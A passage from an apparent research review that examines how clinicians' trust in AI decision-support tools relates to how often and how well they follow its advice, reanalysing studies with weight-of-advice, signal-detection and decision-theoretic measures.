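The formula can also give misleading scores for doctors who already roughly agree with the AI. Suppose a doctor starts at 85, sees that the AI's estimate is 80, and moves to 90 because the agreement reassures her. Her weight is 5/(−5), or −1, which scores her as if she had rejected the advice completely.

The scoring rule may explain some of the difference in switches. Suppose that two dermatologists look at the same malignant lesion:

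| First rating | Advice | Rating at which she counts as switching | Weight of advice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (wrong) | 80 (right) | 61 | 0.68 |
| 80 (right) | 20 (wrong) | 60 | 0.33 |

The doctor who starts out right needs to move only half as far to be recorded as following wrong advice, and she may still think the lesion is probably malignant. Doctors who started in the middle have the opposite effect on the result, because one who began at 55 needed to move only six points toward right advice to count as corrected. The net effect depends on where the sliders started, so the finding that dermatologists switched more readily to wrong advice is less secure than it appears from the counts. A researcher could test the finding by moving the cutoff to 50 and recounting.

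### Telling good advice from bad

A doctor might accept more advice because she has become better at recognizing good advice, or just because she has become readier to accept any advice. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. Let H be the share of correct advice that she accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The measure d′ ("d prime") describes discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. The measure c describes response bias, and is negative for people who readily accept advice and positive for people who are reluctant to accept it.

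| Accepts correct advice (H) | Accepts wrong advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| 84% | 84% | 0 | −1 |
| 16% | 16% | 0 | 1 |

When the clinician's initial decision conflicts with the advice, the hit rate (H) equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate (F) equals 1 − RSR. For the dermatologists, H is 0.100 and F is 0.144, which gives a d′ of −0.22 and a c of 1.17. They were very reluctant to switch, based on c, and showed no ability to switch in the right cases, based on d′.

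The result is quite different if accepting the advice means giving the same final answer as the AI, whether or not there was a conflict. H is then 2,986/4,237, or 0.705, and F is 625/1,115, or 0.561. These rates give a d′ of 0.39 and a c of −0.35, which would describe people who readily accept advice and have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Most of that apparent ability is ordinary diagnostic skill. A doctor who can recognize a melanoma will agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice, even if she never sees the advice. The same formula gives a d′ of 0.48 for the dermatologists' answers before they saw any advice and 0.39 for their answers afterward, so neither result is evidence that they could spot bad advice any better than their own first reading allowed.

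The formulas assume that the evidence for good and bad advice follows normal distributions with equal variance. They also give no finite result when someone accepts all or none of the advice, since z(0) and z(1) are infinite. This would happen often with fewer than three wrong-advice conflicts per doctor, so researchers have to pool the data or adjust the extreme values.

Separating discrimination from bias is especially useful for judging explanations, which designers often add to help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features of the case. But they lowered RSR compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1% and 25%. People followed more of the good advice and more of the bad, which suggests a change in c more than in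 d′. (The dermatologists' trust ratings went with the same pattern, a higher RAIR and a lower RSR.)

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without clear evidence that people have become better at rejecting wrong advice. Adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another, but the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that was not significant. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall score, even if they are no better at noticing errors.

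*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) also goes beyond agreement and measures how much an AI influences its users. The AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays, whereas people reading MRI scans tended to stick with their first answer, and agreement scores did not show such differences.

### Relying too little or in the wrong cases

A hospital whose doctors do worse than its AI needs to know whether to encourage them to follow it more or help them choose when to follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definitions of appropriate reliance can point to the wrong remedy. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, but researchers who classify the errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss came from accepting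 wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

The contradiction arises, in their view, because the usual definitions mix two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right overall, or they may misjudge when it is right. Guo and colleagues separate these by comparing people's actual score, B, with three scores that an ideal decision-maker could achieve:

- R₀ is the score from always following whichever is better on average, the human or the AI.
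- R is the score from making the best choice between them in every case.
- Rᵐ is the score from adopting the AI's answer in the same share of conflicts as the real people did, but in the best possible cases.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that combining human and AI could add, and it serves as the unit of measurement:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

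Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

The dermatologists' counts are enough for a rough version of this calculation, if the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right.

| Decision-maker | Conflicts in which she adopts the AI's answer | Right answers (of 5,352) |
|---|---|---|
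| The real dermatologists (B) | 221 | 3,476 (64.9%) |
| Ideal choice of the same number of switches (Rᵐ) | 221 | 3,643 (68.1%) |
| Always follows the AI (R₀) | 1,953 | 4,237 (79.2%) |
| Ideal choice in every case (R) | 1,384 | 4,806 (89.8%) |

The dermatologists fell 1,330 right answers short of the ideal. They lost 1,163 of these by switching too rarely and 167 by switching in the wrong cases. Dividing each number by 569, the difference in right answers between R₀ and R, gives a reliance loss of 2.04 and a discrimination loss of 0.29.

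The dermatologists hardly ever switched, so they had few opportunities to switch wrongly, and their small discrimination loss does not mean that they chose well. Had they picked their 221 switches at random from all the conflicts, the loss would have been about 129 right answers instead of 167. But they would have gained far more by following the AI more often than by choosing their few switches better.

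No real doctor could reach 89.8%, because nobody always knows whether the doctor or the AI is right. Guo and colleagues use the same kind of upper bound in their main analysis and check their conclusions with a more conservative estimate. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random ones, which they cannot. If all of an AI's errors are undetectable, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the human on average, and never if it is worse. The 89.8% bound is probably very generous, because the skin-lesion study planted the AI's errors at random, so a dermatologist could not learn which kinds of lesion the AI tended to get wrong and had only her own reading of the image to go on.

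The relative sizes of the losses can be very different when the AI is about as good as the people it advises. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling these people to be more skeptical would have helped little, and Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people recognize where the AI is likely to fail.

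The framework can also show that an experiment was badly suited to its purpose. In another study that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' opinions. Such a study can measure how much people follow the AI, but it can hardly show whether people and AI do better together.

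The method works with any scoring rule. This matters in medicine because missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole, but accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. To weight them differently, a researcher would need separate eight-cell tables for malignant and benign lesions, and the ideal amount of reliance might then change.

### Does asking for a first answer change the second?

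RAIR, RSR and the method of Guo and colleagues all require the clinician's own answer, and asking for it may change how she responds to the advice. Once she has committed to an answer, she might defend it against good advice. She might also have thought harder about the case, which could help her reject bad advice. In many clinics the software shows its result immediately, so a two-step experiment could be measuring behavior caused by its own design.

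In their dropout experiment, Spillner and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give a first answer before seeing the AI's prediction (the two-step group) or to see the prediction at once (the one-step group). The two-step group accepted wrong advice more often, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step group. The opposite would be expected if committing to an answer made people stubborn or careful. The two-step group also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, though this difference was not quite significant.

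Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. The participants were playing a role for a small fixed payment, their decisions had no real consequences, and the AI made only four mistakes, so the effect might not carry over to clinicians. But low motivation doesn't easily explain the effect, because bored participants in the two-step group could have saved time by keeping their first answer.

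Earlier experiments found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues cite a study of veterinary radiologists who were less likely to agree with an AI if they had answered first. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking for a first answer reduced over-reliance more than giving explanations did. The veterinary study is the closest to clinical practice. If its result holds for dermatologists, Küper's RAIR of 10.0% is lower than it would be in a clinic that shows the AI's rating immediately. Overall, the evidence supports the objection that the design changes behavior, but not a standard correction, because the direction of the change varies.

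A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing groups. If one random group decides without advice and another sees the advice at once, the difference in their error rates on cases where the advice is wrong measures the average harm from the advice. Lyell and colleagues similarly compared students' errors with and without alerts in a prescribing simulation, though the same students worked under both conditions. Group averages can't show which individual answers changed, however. If advice corrects ten doctors and misleads ten others, the average stays the same.

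Spillner and colleagues recommend using two-step studies to learn how people's judgments differ from an AI's, then testing in the intended workflow before relying on the results. A hospital that plans to show advice immediately should therefore treat RAIR and RSR as evidence about how its doctors handle disagreement with the AI, not as forecasts of error rates on the ward.

### Negotiating with advice

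Clinicians can respond to treatment advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, based on real records. They decided on the first patient's treatment without help. For the other three, an AI recommended amounts of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

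Clinicians chose the same combination as the AI about 42% of the time. Without seeing the recommendation, they did so 33% of the time, so the advice seems to have had a modest effect. The transcripts show more variety than these figures suggest:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others |
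| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation entirely or dismissed it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One clinician in the largest group did not necessarily disagree with starting a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids failed. A binary measure would count this as a rejection, although the patient might still receive exactly what the AI recommended. Another clinician agreed with the AI's general plan and was happy to let it set the dose.

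Advice may also change a decision without bringing it closer to the AI's. Clinicians made the same choice as the majority of unaided senior physicians 50% of the time with the AI's help, down from 63% without it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the majority's choice, only six fully matched the AI's. The advice may have made clinicians doubt their usual judgment without persuading them to follow it, though the sample was small and the differences were not significant.

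*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), by two of the same researchers and two others, extends this into a general criticism of reliance measures. Clinicians often rely on only part of a recommendation, and experiments may give the AI a role it would not have in practice. The AI's task may also be only a small part of the clinician's. In an experiment, a wrong diagnosis from the AI might mislead a doctor, but on a ward it might prompt her to order a test that reveals the right one. Clinicians may also use the AI in ways that accuracy scores don't measure, such as to explain a decision to a patient or a colleague.

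Better measurement can address much of the criticism about partial reliance. A researcher could score the fluid, drug, dose and timing separately, using the weight of advice for the doses. Following the patient for several hours would show whether a clinician who postponed a treatment later gave it. Finer scoring is needed even in the skin-lesion study, which has a simple question and a definite answer, because its eight-cell table discarded the partial movement that its sliders recorded.

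The lack of a ground truth is harder to overcome. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for each of the four sepsis patients, so Sivaraman and colleagues could compare decisions only with the AI's recommendation, the original clinician's choice and the majority view. Without a right answer, RAIR, RSR, d′ and over-reliance are undefined, however carefully the behavior is recorded. Agreement can still be calculated, but it cannot be used to judge whether the clinicians who ignored the AI were right to do so.

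The 2025 paper recommends making experiments more realistic, not abandoning trust and reliance measures. For example, radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting one. This format would suit studies of language-model assistants, whose advice often contains several suggestions of differing quality. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures come from tasks where the correct answer is fixed and the user can only accept or reject the advice, and that generative AI may need different measures. A panel of experts could judge each suggestion, and a researcher could then check which ones the clinician used. But the panel would have to agree on which suggestions were correct, and the experts who reviewed the Seoul drug alerts often disagreed.

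## Whether stated trust predicts what clinicians do

Doctors' trust scores could predict how often they follow a system's advice without predicting how well they choose which advice to follow. Suppose doctors with high trust accept 84% of the system's good advice and 50% of its bad advice, while doctors with low trust accept 50% of the good advice and 16% of the bad. The high-trust doctors follow the system much more often, but both groups are equally able to tell good advice from bad (d′ is about 1 for each).

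Most studies find a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Trust predicts how much people rely on a system, though usually weakly, and there is very little evidence that it predicts how well they rely on it.

### How strongly trust and reliance go together

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more than others did not necessarily depend on it more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, complains that researchers often treat dependence (reliance in the broad sense) as interchangeable with trust, "as if they have a correlation of 1".

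Newer experiments with AI advice give similar results. Küper and colleagues found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. Spillner and colleagues had laypeople predict which students would drop out and then complete a trust questionnaire. Trust had a correlation of 0.25 with each of two measures of reliance. The correlation was higher in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking facts with an AI's help.

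| Study | Measure of reliance | Correlation with trust | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Weight of advice | 0.24 | 6% |
| Spillner and colleagues | Agreement with the AI | 0.25 | 6% |
| Spillner and colleagues | Switching to the AI's answer | 0.25 | 6% |
| *Show me the evidence* | Following the AI's recommendation | 0.43 | 18% |

A correlation of 0.25 is of little use for judging individuals. Among doctors with above-average trust, about 58% would also be above average in reliance (assuming both are normally distributed), compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

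The fact-checking study's positive overall correlation between trust and agreement calls for some caution. The correlations reported for three groups that saw different kinds of explanation are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall only if the groups differ greatly in both trust and agreement, so an error in the signs seems more likely. One participant's comment does fit the overall result: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

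These experiments may understate the relationship somewhat. Each person made few decisions, so chance has a large influence on individual scores, which lowers any correlation. If chance accounted for half the variation in the scores, an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to an underlying one of about 0.35, which would still leave most of the variation in reliance unexplained.

The correlation could also arise partly because reliance affects trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may also trust an AI because its predictions match their own. A doctor who agrees with the system on nearly every patient may rate it highly, and Raees and Papangelis point out that she could do so without properly assessing its advice. In both the skin-lesion and dropout experiments,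 participants rated their trust only after the task, so either process could have contributed to the correlation.

People who report different levels of trust may also behave similarly. In the dropout experiment, people who felt they knew little about universities reported lower trust in the AI than those who felt knowledgeable, but they relied on it about as much.

### Intentions counted as behavior

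Some of the strongest evidence that trust is a useful predictor concerns what people intend to do. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted whether people intended to use AI. Like the studies of intention described earlier, this is weak evidence about which recommendations people will accept.

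Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, report a correlation of 0.61 between what they call cognitive trust and behavioral trust. Three physicians reviewed 315 written cases with images. Two versions of OpenAI's o3 model had answered each case, one with tools such as literature search and a clinical calculator and one without. The physicians compared the two versions' reasoning and judged which they were willing to trust. They then ranked the final answers of three models, including the older GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them.

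When a physician preferred the reasoning of the version with tools, its answer came first in 153 of 265 cases (58%). When the physician rejected its reasoning, its answer came first in only 1 of 50 cases. This relationship is strong, but both measures are opinions. The physicians did not treat patients or give answers of their own that the AI might have changed. Someone who has just praised a model's reasoning is also likely to say she would adopt its answer.

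Yan and colleagues count a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and report this for 49 of the tool-using model's 205 wrong answers (24%). But the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong, so some of the 49 may have been the least bad choice. They also count a correct answer ranked second or third as aversion to AI, although two models could both be right and only one could come first. That probably inflates the 53% aversion they report for the version without tools. The rankings help show which explanations physicians like, but they can't show how often physicians would follow the advice.

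### Trust changes more than behavior

Trust ratings are a poor way to compare doctors, and they may also exaggerate changes in how much doctors rely on a system, for instance after a software update. Patton and Wickens looked at experiments that varied the reliability of the automation and found that, as reliability increased, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their dependence.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. They describe a similar result from one of these, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people's reliance on the AI fell less than their trust did after the AI made errors. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, the level of risk affected people's stated trust more than it affected their reliance.

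A smaller change in behavior can be perfectly sensible. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 65% of the time and the system's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. She has good reason to trust it less. But when she disagrees with the system and can't tell who is right, following it is probably still the better choice. Her reliance should fall sharply only if the system becomes less accurate than she is, or if she can recognize the cases in which it fails. (Comparisons of speed also depend on how researchers convert a trust scale and a rate of behavior into common units.)

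Stated opinions can also change when the advice has not. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, physicians made diagnoses from chest X-rays and were given advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy regardless of its supposed source.

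The radiologists' diagnoses showed no sign that they were wary of the AI's mistakes, although a hospital might have expected them to be from their ratings alone. However, the study used only eight X-rays, and its sample was skewed toward less experienced physicians. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that a web-based task cannot fully reproduce the risk of a real decision.

A questionnaire can miss an improvement too. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, but not when told its overall accuracy. Yet those who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better, so a hospital that tested the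 same change with a survey about understanding would have concluded that the change had failed.

### More good advice and more bad

In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

The paper gives the share of variation that trust explained as 24.1% for RAIR and 21% for RSR, which would be a much stronger relationship than the 5.8% for weight of advice. These figures appear to be the correlation, R, printed in place of its square. With one predictor, R² can be recovered from the F statistic and the residual degrees of freedom:

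R² = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

The formula gives 13.9 / (13.9 + 222), or 5.9%, for RAIR and 10.2 / (10.2 + 222), or 4.4%, for RSR. The square roots of these values are 0.243 and 0.210, almost exactly the printed percentages. For the weight of advice, the same formula gives 5.8%, as the paper reports.

The regression coefficients show how little the extra trust was worth. Each additional point on the five-point trust scale went with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 points lower. Starting from the group's averages, the change looks like this:

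| | Average dermatologist | One more point of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (RAIR) | 10.0% | 15% |
| Keeps a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Discrimination (d′) | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Response bias (c) | 1.17 | 0.91 |

The lower value of c indicates that a more trusting dermatologist is more willing to accept advice, but she is no better at choosing when to accept it. She would still do slightly better overall, because the average dermatologist had about 6.2 conflicts in which the AI was right and she was wrong, and only 2.6 in which she was right and the AI was wrong. An extra point of trust would therefore gain her about 0.31 right answers and lose her 0.18, a net gain of roughly one right answer in every 180 images.

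That small gain depends on how often the AI was right. If it had been wrong in half of the conflicts, the same change in behavior would have made her less accurate. A hospital therefore can't use a trust score to judge whether its doctors are relying on a system appropriately unless it also knows how their accuracy compares with the system's.

### Trusting wrong advice less and accepting it anyway

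In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians about their trust in each recommendation separately. The participants, recruited through a paid online panel, each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The model's output was correct for 10 of the patients and deliberately wrong for 11.

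Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then, on the same screen, rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterward, participants learned whether the recommendation was correct, and they won 10 points for a right decision or lost 10 for a wrong one.

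Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of them. The difference in trust scores was 0.77 points (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04) after adjustment for factors such as the difficulty of the case and its place in the sequence.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected or unanswered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 568 (83.5%) | 112 (16.5%) | 680 |
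| Wrong | 374 (50.0%) | 374 (50.0%) | 748 |

With H at 0.835 and F at 0.5, d′ is about 0.97 and c about −0.49. The nurses could tell good recommendations from bad moderately well, and they leaned toward accepting. For the dermatologists, d′ was 0.39 and c was −0.35, counting any final answer that matched the AI's as acceptance. The tasks are too different to conclude that the nurses had better judgment. Both d′ values also reflect ordinary diagnostic skill.

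A leaning toward acceptance is surprising when the AI was wrong more often than right, especially since participants saw the correct answer after every case. The order of the cases may have contributed, because the first four recommendations were all correct. In one of the two series of cases, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over those four cases, then dropped to 3.56 for the fifth, where the AI made its first wrong recommendation. Across both series, 28 of the 68 participants accepted that wrong recommendation.

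Participants' errors came more from difficulty telling good advice from bad than from leaning toward trusting the AI. They made the right decision in 942 of 1,428 cases (66%). With the same d′ but no leaning in either direction, they would have been right about 69% of the time, so persuading them to trust the AI less would have raised their accuracy by only about three percentage points.

Choudhury and colleagues correctly conclude that lower trust in wrong advice does not ensure that people reject it, but trust may still have predicted their decisions. Suppose trust scores for wrong recommendations average 4, scores for correct ones average 0.42 standard deviations higher (the adjusted difference in this study), and everyone accepts a recommendation whenever they rate it above 4. Trust would then predict every decision, and participants would still accept half of the wrong recommendations.

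In that example they would accept about 66% of the correct recommendations, but the real participants accepted 83.5%. The participants therefore seem to have distinguished good advice from bad more sharply in their decisions than in their trust ratings. The comparison is rough, because the 0.42 is an adjusted figure and the raw difference may be larger. Still, the results give no reason to think that participants sensed errors when rating their trust but ignored them when deciding.

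If stated trust predicts what clinicians do, each participant should be more likely to accept the recommendations she trusts more. Choudhury and colleagues did not test this. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because one of the three trust items asks how likely the participant is to act on the recommendation, and she had just recorded whether she accepted it. Dropping that item, and asking about trust before the decision in a random half of the cases, would make the test fairer.

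The counts also depend on how 50 missing answers are treated. In one series, the page moved on after 45 seconds, and the researchers counted any decision not made by then as a rejection. Without these missing answers, participants accepted 374 of 724 wrong recommendations (51.7%) and rejected 86 of 654 correct ones (13.1%), which gives a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −0.58. The conclusion is the same, but about a quarter of the apparent rejections of correct recommendations were timeouts.

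The study has more serious limits. Nurses do not usually make all the diagnoses in primary care, so the task may have been unfamiliar to many of them. Nobody verified that participants were clinicians. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 medical textbook as a reference, and one physician reviewed them. The correct and wrong recommendations came in a fixed order, so part of the difference in trust could come from the particular cases.

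Before the cases began, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI in general. Their answers were not clearly related to how much they later trusted individual recommendations, but their stated intention to use AI was. If general trust does not predict even a clinician's later trust ratings, it is unlikely to predict her decisions well.

### Attitudes and misleading labels

Two experiments found no relationship between doctors' opinions about AI and their treatment decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 doctors decide whether to give 60 fictitious patients an experimental drug. An AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors could have discovered this because they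 saw each outcome immediately.

In one study, doctors gave a drug to 89% of the patients an AI had labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and thought it worked better in the first group. Afterward they rated the reliability of the AI's classification from 1 to 5 and completed a 20-item questionnaire about AI. Doctors who thought the classification more reliable, or who viewed AI in general more favorably, did not follow the labels significantly more closely, though the researchers had expected them to.

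The result for reliability is striking because the question concerned the same AI and came after 60 decisions. But it rests on a single question and only about 100 doctors. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of that size would miss it about half the time, so the result is compatible with the weak correlations in the other experiments. Vinas and colleagues suggest that unconscious attitudes to technology might have guided the doctors instead, but they did not measure these attitudes. A simpler explanation is that the doctors had little information besides the labels at the start, and that a doctor who rarely treats "barely sensitive" patients sees few of the recoveries that would change her mind.

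The second experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* shows how much harm such labels can do. This time the drug was useless, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they received it. A new group of 118 doctors gave it to 78% of patients labeled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, on a scale where the correct answer was 0. The experiment no longer included the questions about AI, so it can't show whether the more skeptical doctors did better.

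*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) is a larger study of prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, who ran the eye-tracking experiment described earlier. In it, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients, sometimes with an AI's suggestion and sometimes with an explanation as well. The AI's suggestions influenced their doses, but neither their attitudes to AI nor their clinical experience correlated with their AI-supported decisions. Their stated opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

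### Asking just before each decision

Most of these studies may have underestimated how well trust predicts behavior because of the questions they used and when clinicians answered them. General attitudes to AI are only distantly related to any particular decision, and a single rating at the end of a task reflects the whole task rather than any one decision. Trust might predict behavior better if researchers asked clinicians about the system they were using, once they had some experience with it and shortly before each decision.

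Küper, Spillner and Vinas asked about trust in the same system after some experience with it, and still found correlations with behavior of about 0.25 or nothing significant. When the question is asked seems to matter more. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked doctors recruited online to diagnose 30 patients each from written symptoms, choosing among four possible diagnoses. For each patient, the doctors answered, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the doctor did on the next patient.

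| Doctor's trust before the decision | What the doctor did | At that level of trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 26% | 8% |
| Low | Rejected a correct diagnosis | 68% | 40% |

Doctors had about four times the odds of accepting a wrong diagnosis when their trust was high, and about three times the odds of rejecting a correct one when it was low. These differences are considerably larger than one would expect from a correlation of 0.25. Doctors also rated their trust before making the decision, so they could not have adjusted the rating to match it.

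This is the best support for the objection, but it comes from a small experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited 20 doctors for each condition, and the AI was right about 71% of the time, so one condition would include only about 170 wrong AI diagnoses. Some of the difference may also reflect differences between doctors, if those who always trusted the AI also always followed it. And the participants learned the correct answer within seconds. A doctor on a ward may wait weeks to find out whether the system was right, or never find out, so she would have much less chance to adjust her trust to its performance.

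Even here, trust predicted how much the doctors relied on the AI but not how well they judged when to rely on it. Doctors with high trust accepted more of its wrong diagnoses, those with low trust rejected more of its correct ones, and no level of trust protected against both mistakes.

Frequent trust ratings could still be useful to designers. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI argue against its own answer when users' trust was high and for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across their experiments, some of which involved laypeople answering science questions. They also tried to estimate trust from behavior during the task, so that people would not have to keep rating it, but none of their methods could accurately predict when trust was high or low.

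Of the kinds of stated trust discussed here, only ratings of a particular recommendation, as in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, varied with whether the advice was right. Physicians in the X-ray experiment described earlier also rated correct advice as more useful. This is probably because clinicians have compared the advice with what they know about the patient by the time they rate it. The rating then reflects their judgment of the case, and may add little information beyond the decision they make on the same grounds.

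### Which predictors have the best evidence

A doctor who moderately trusts a system may follow it if she is unsure of her own judgment and ignore it if she is certain. In Patton's experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. This effect of self-confidence would help explain why trust alone predicts so little.

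Confidence played a smaller role among the dermatologists. Those who were more confident in their first answers moved less toward the AI's advice and had a higher RSR. Judging by the model's F statistic, trust, confidence and their interaction together explained about 8% of the variation in weight of advice, compared with 5.8% for trust alone. (The paper gives 25%, which does not match its F statistic.) Confidence did not change the effect of trust.

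Confidence, unlike trust, was also associated with greater accuracy. More confident dermatologists were no less likely to switch to correct advice when their own answer was wrong. Küper and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence need not interfere with good use of the AI. But they inferred confidence from the slider, counting any rating within 20 points of either end as confident. A rating near either end has to move further to count as a switch, so some of the relationship between confidence and RSR comes from the scoring.

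The evidence on experience is mixed. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, with a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, which again suggests that they were less willing to accept advice, not better or worse at judging it. The AI raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points among those with more than five years in the specialty and by 0.7 among the others, but the difference was not significant. Among the intensive care doctors, experience was unrelated to AI-supported decisions. In the mammogram experiment described at the start, experience partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions.

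Choudhury and colleagues found that the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was 0.70 points wider among participants with more than ten years of experience. The gap was also wider among more self-confident participants. This could mean that experienced clinicians are better at spotting bad advice, but the researchers treat it as a hypothesis because the analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. The finding also concerns the trust participants reported, not whether they accepted the recommendations.

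The table ranks the predictors by how good the evidence is that they predict reliance.

| Predictor | How much clinicians rely | How well they rely |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, asked just before the decision | Yes, fairly strongly, in one small experiment | No, it goes with more acceptance of good and bad advice |
| Trust in the system, asked once after the task | Yes, but weakly (about 6% of the variation) | No, for the same reason |
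| Confidence in one's own answer | Yes, modestly | Possibly, because confident answers are more often right |
| Clinical experience | Inconsistent | Inconsistent, with some protection against wrong advice |
| General trust in technology | Slightly, through trust in the system | No |
| General attitude to AI | No relationship found | No good evidence |

The order could change, because no study has compared all of these in the same clinicians. Küper and colleagues planned to include most of them in a single model, but the model fitted the data poorly and they tested each factor separately. It is therefore hard to say, for example, whether experience itself matters or whether it matters mainly because experienced doctors are more confident.

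A hospital that wants to know which doctors are likely to accept wrong advice could also test them directly. Srinivasan and Thomason mention work by Swaroop and colleagues that used probe questions to estimate how likely each person was to over-rely later. If a handful of test cases predicted a doctor's later mistakes better than her trust score did, the hospital would have little reason to use the score for that purpose, but nobody seems to have compared the two with clinicians.

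## Stated and logged measures compared in working hospitals and clinics

Several hospitals have surveyed clinicians about an AI tool and also logged how the same clinicians used it. The two measures differ most clearly on time. Clinicians say that a tool makes their work quicker or easier, but the logs show almost no time saved. Clinicians have also given good survey ratings to software that offers treatment advice, yet they often did not follow the advice.

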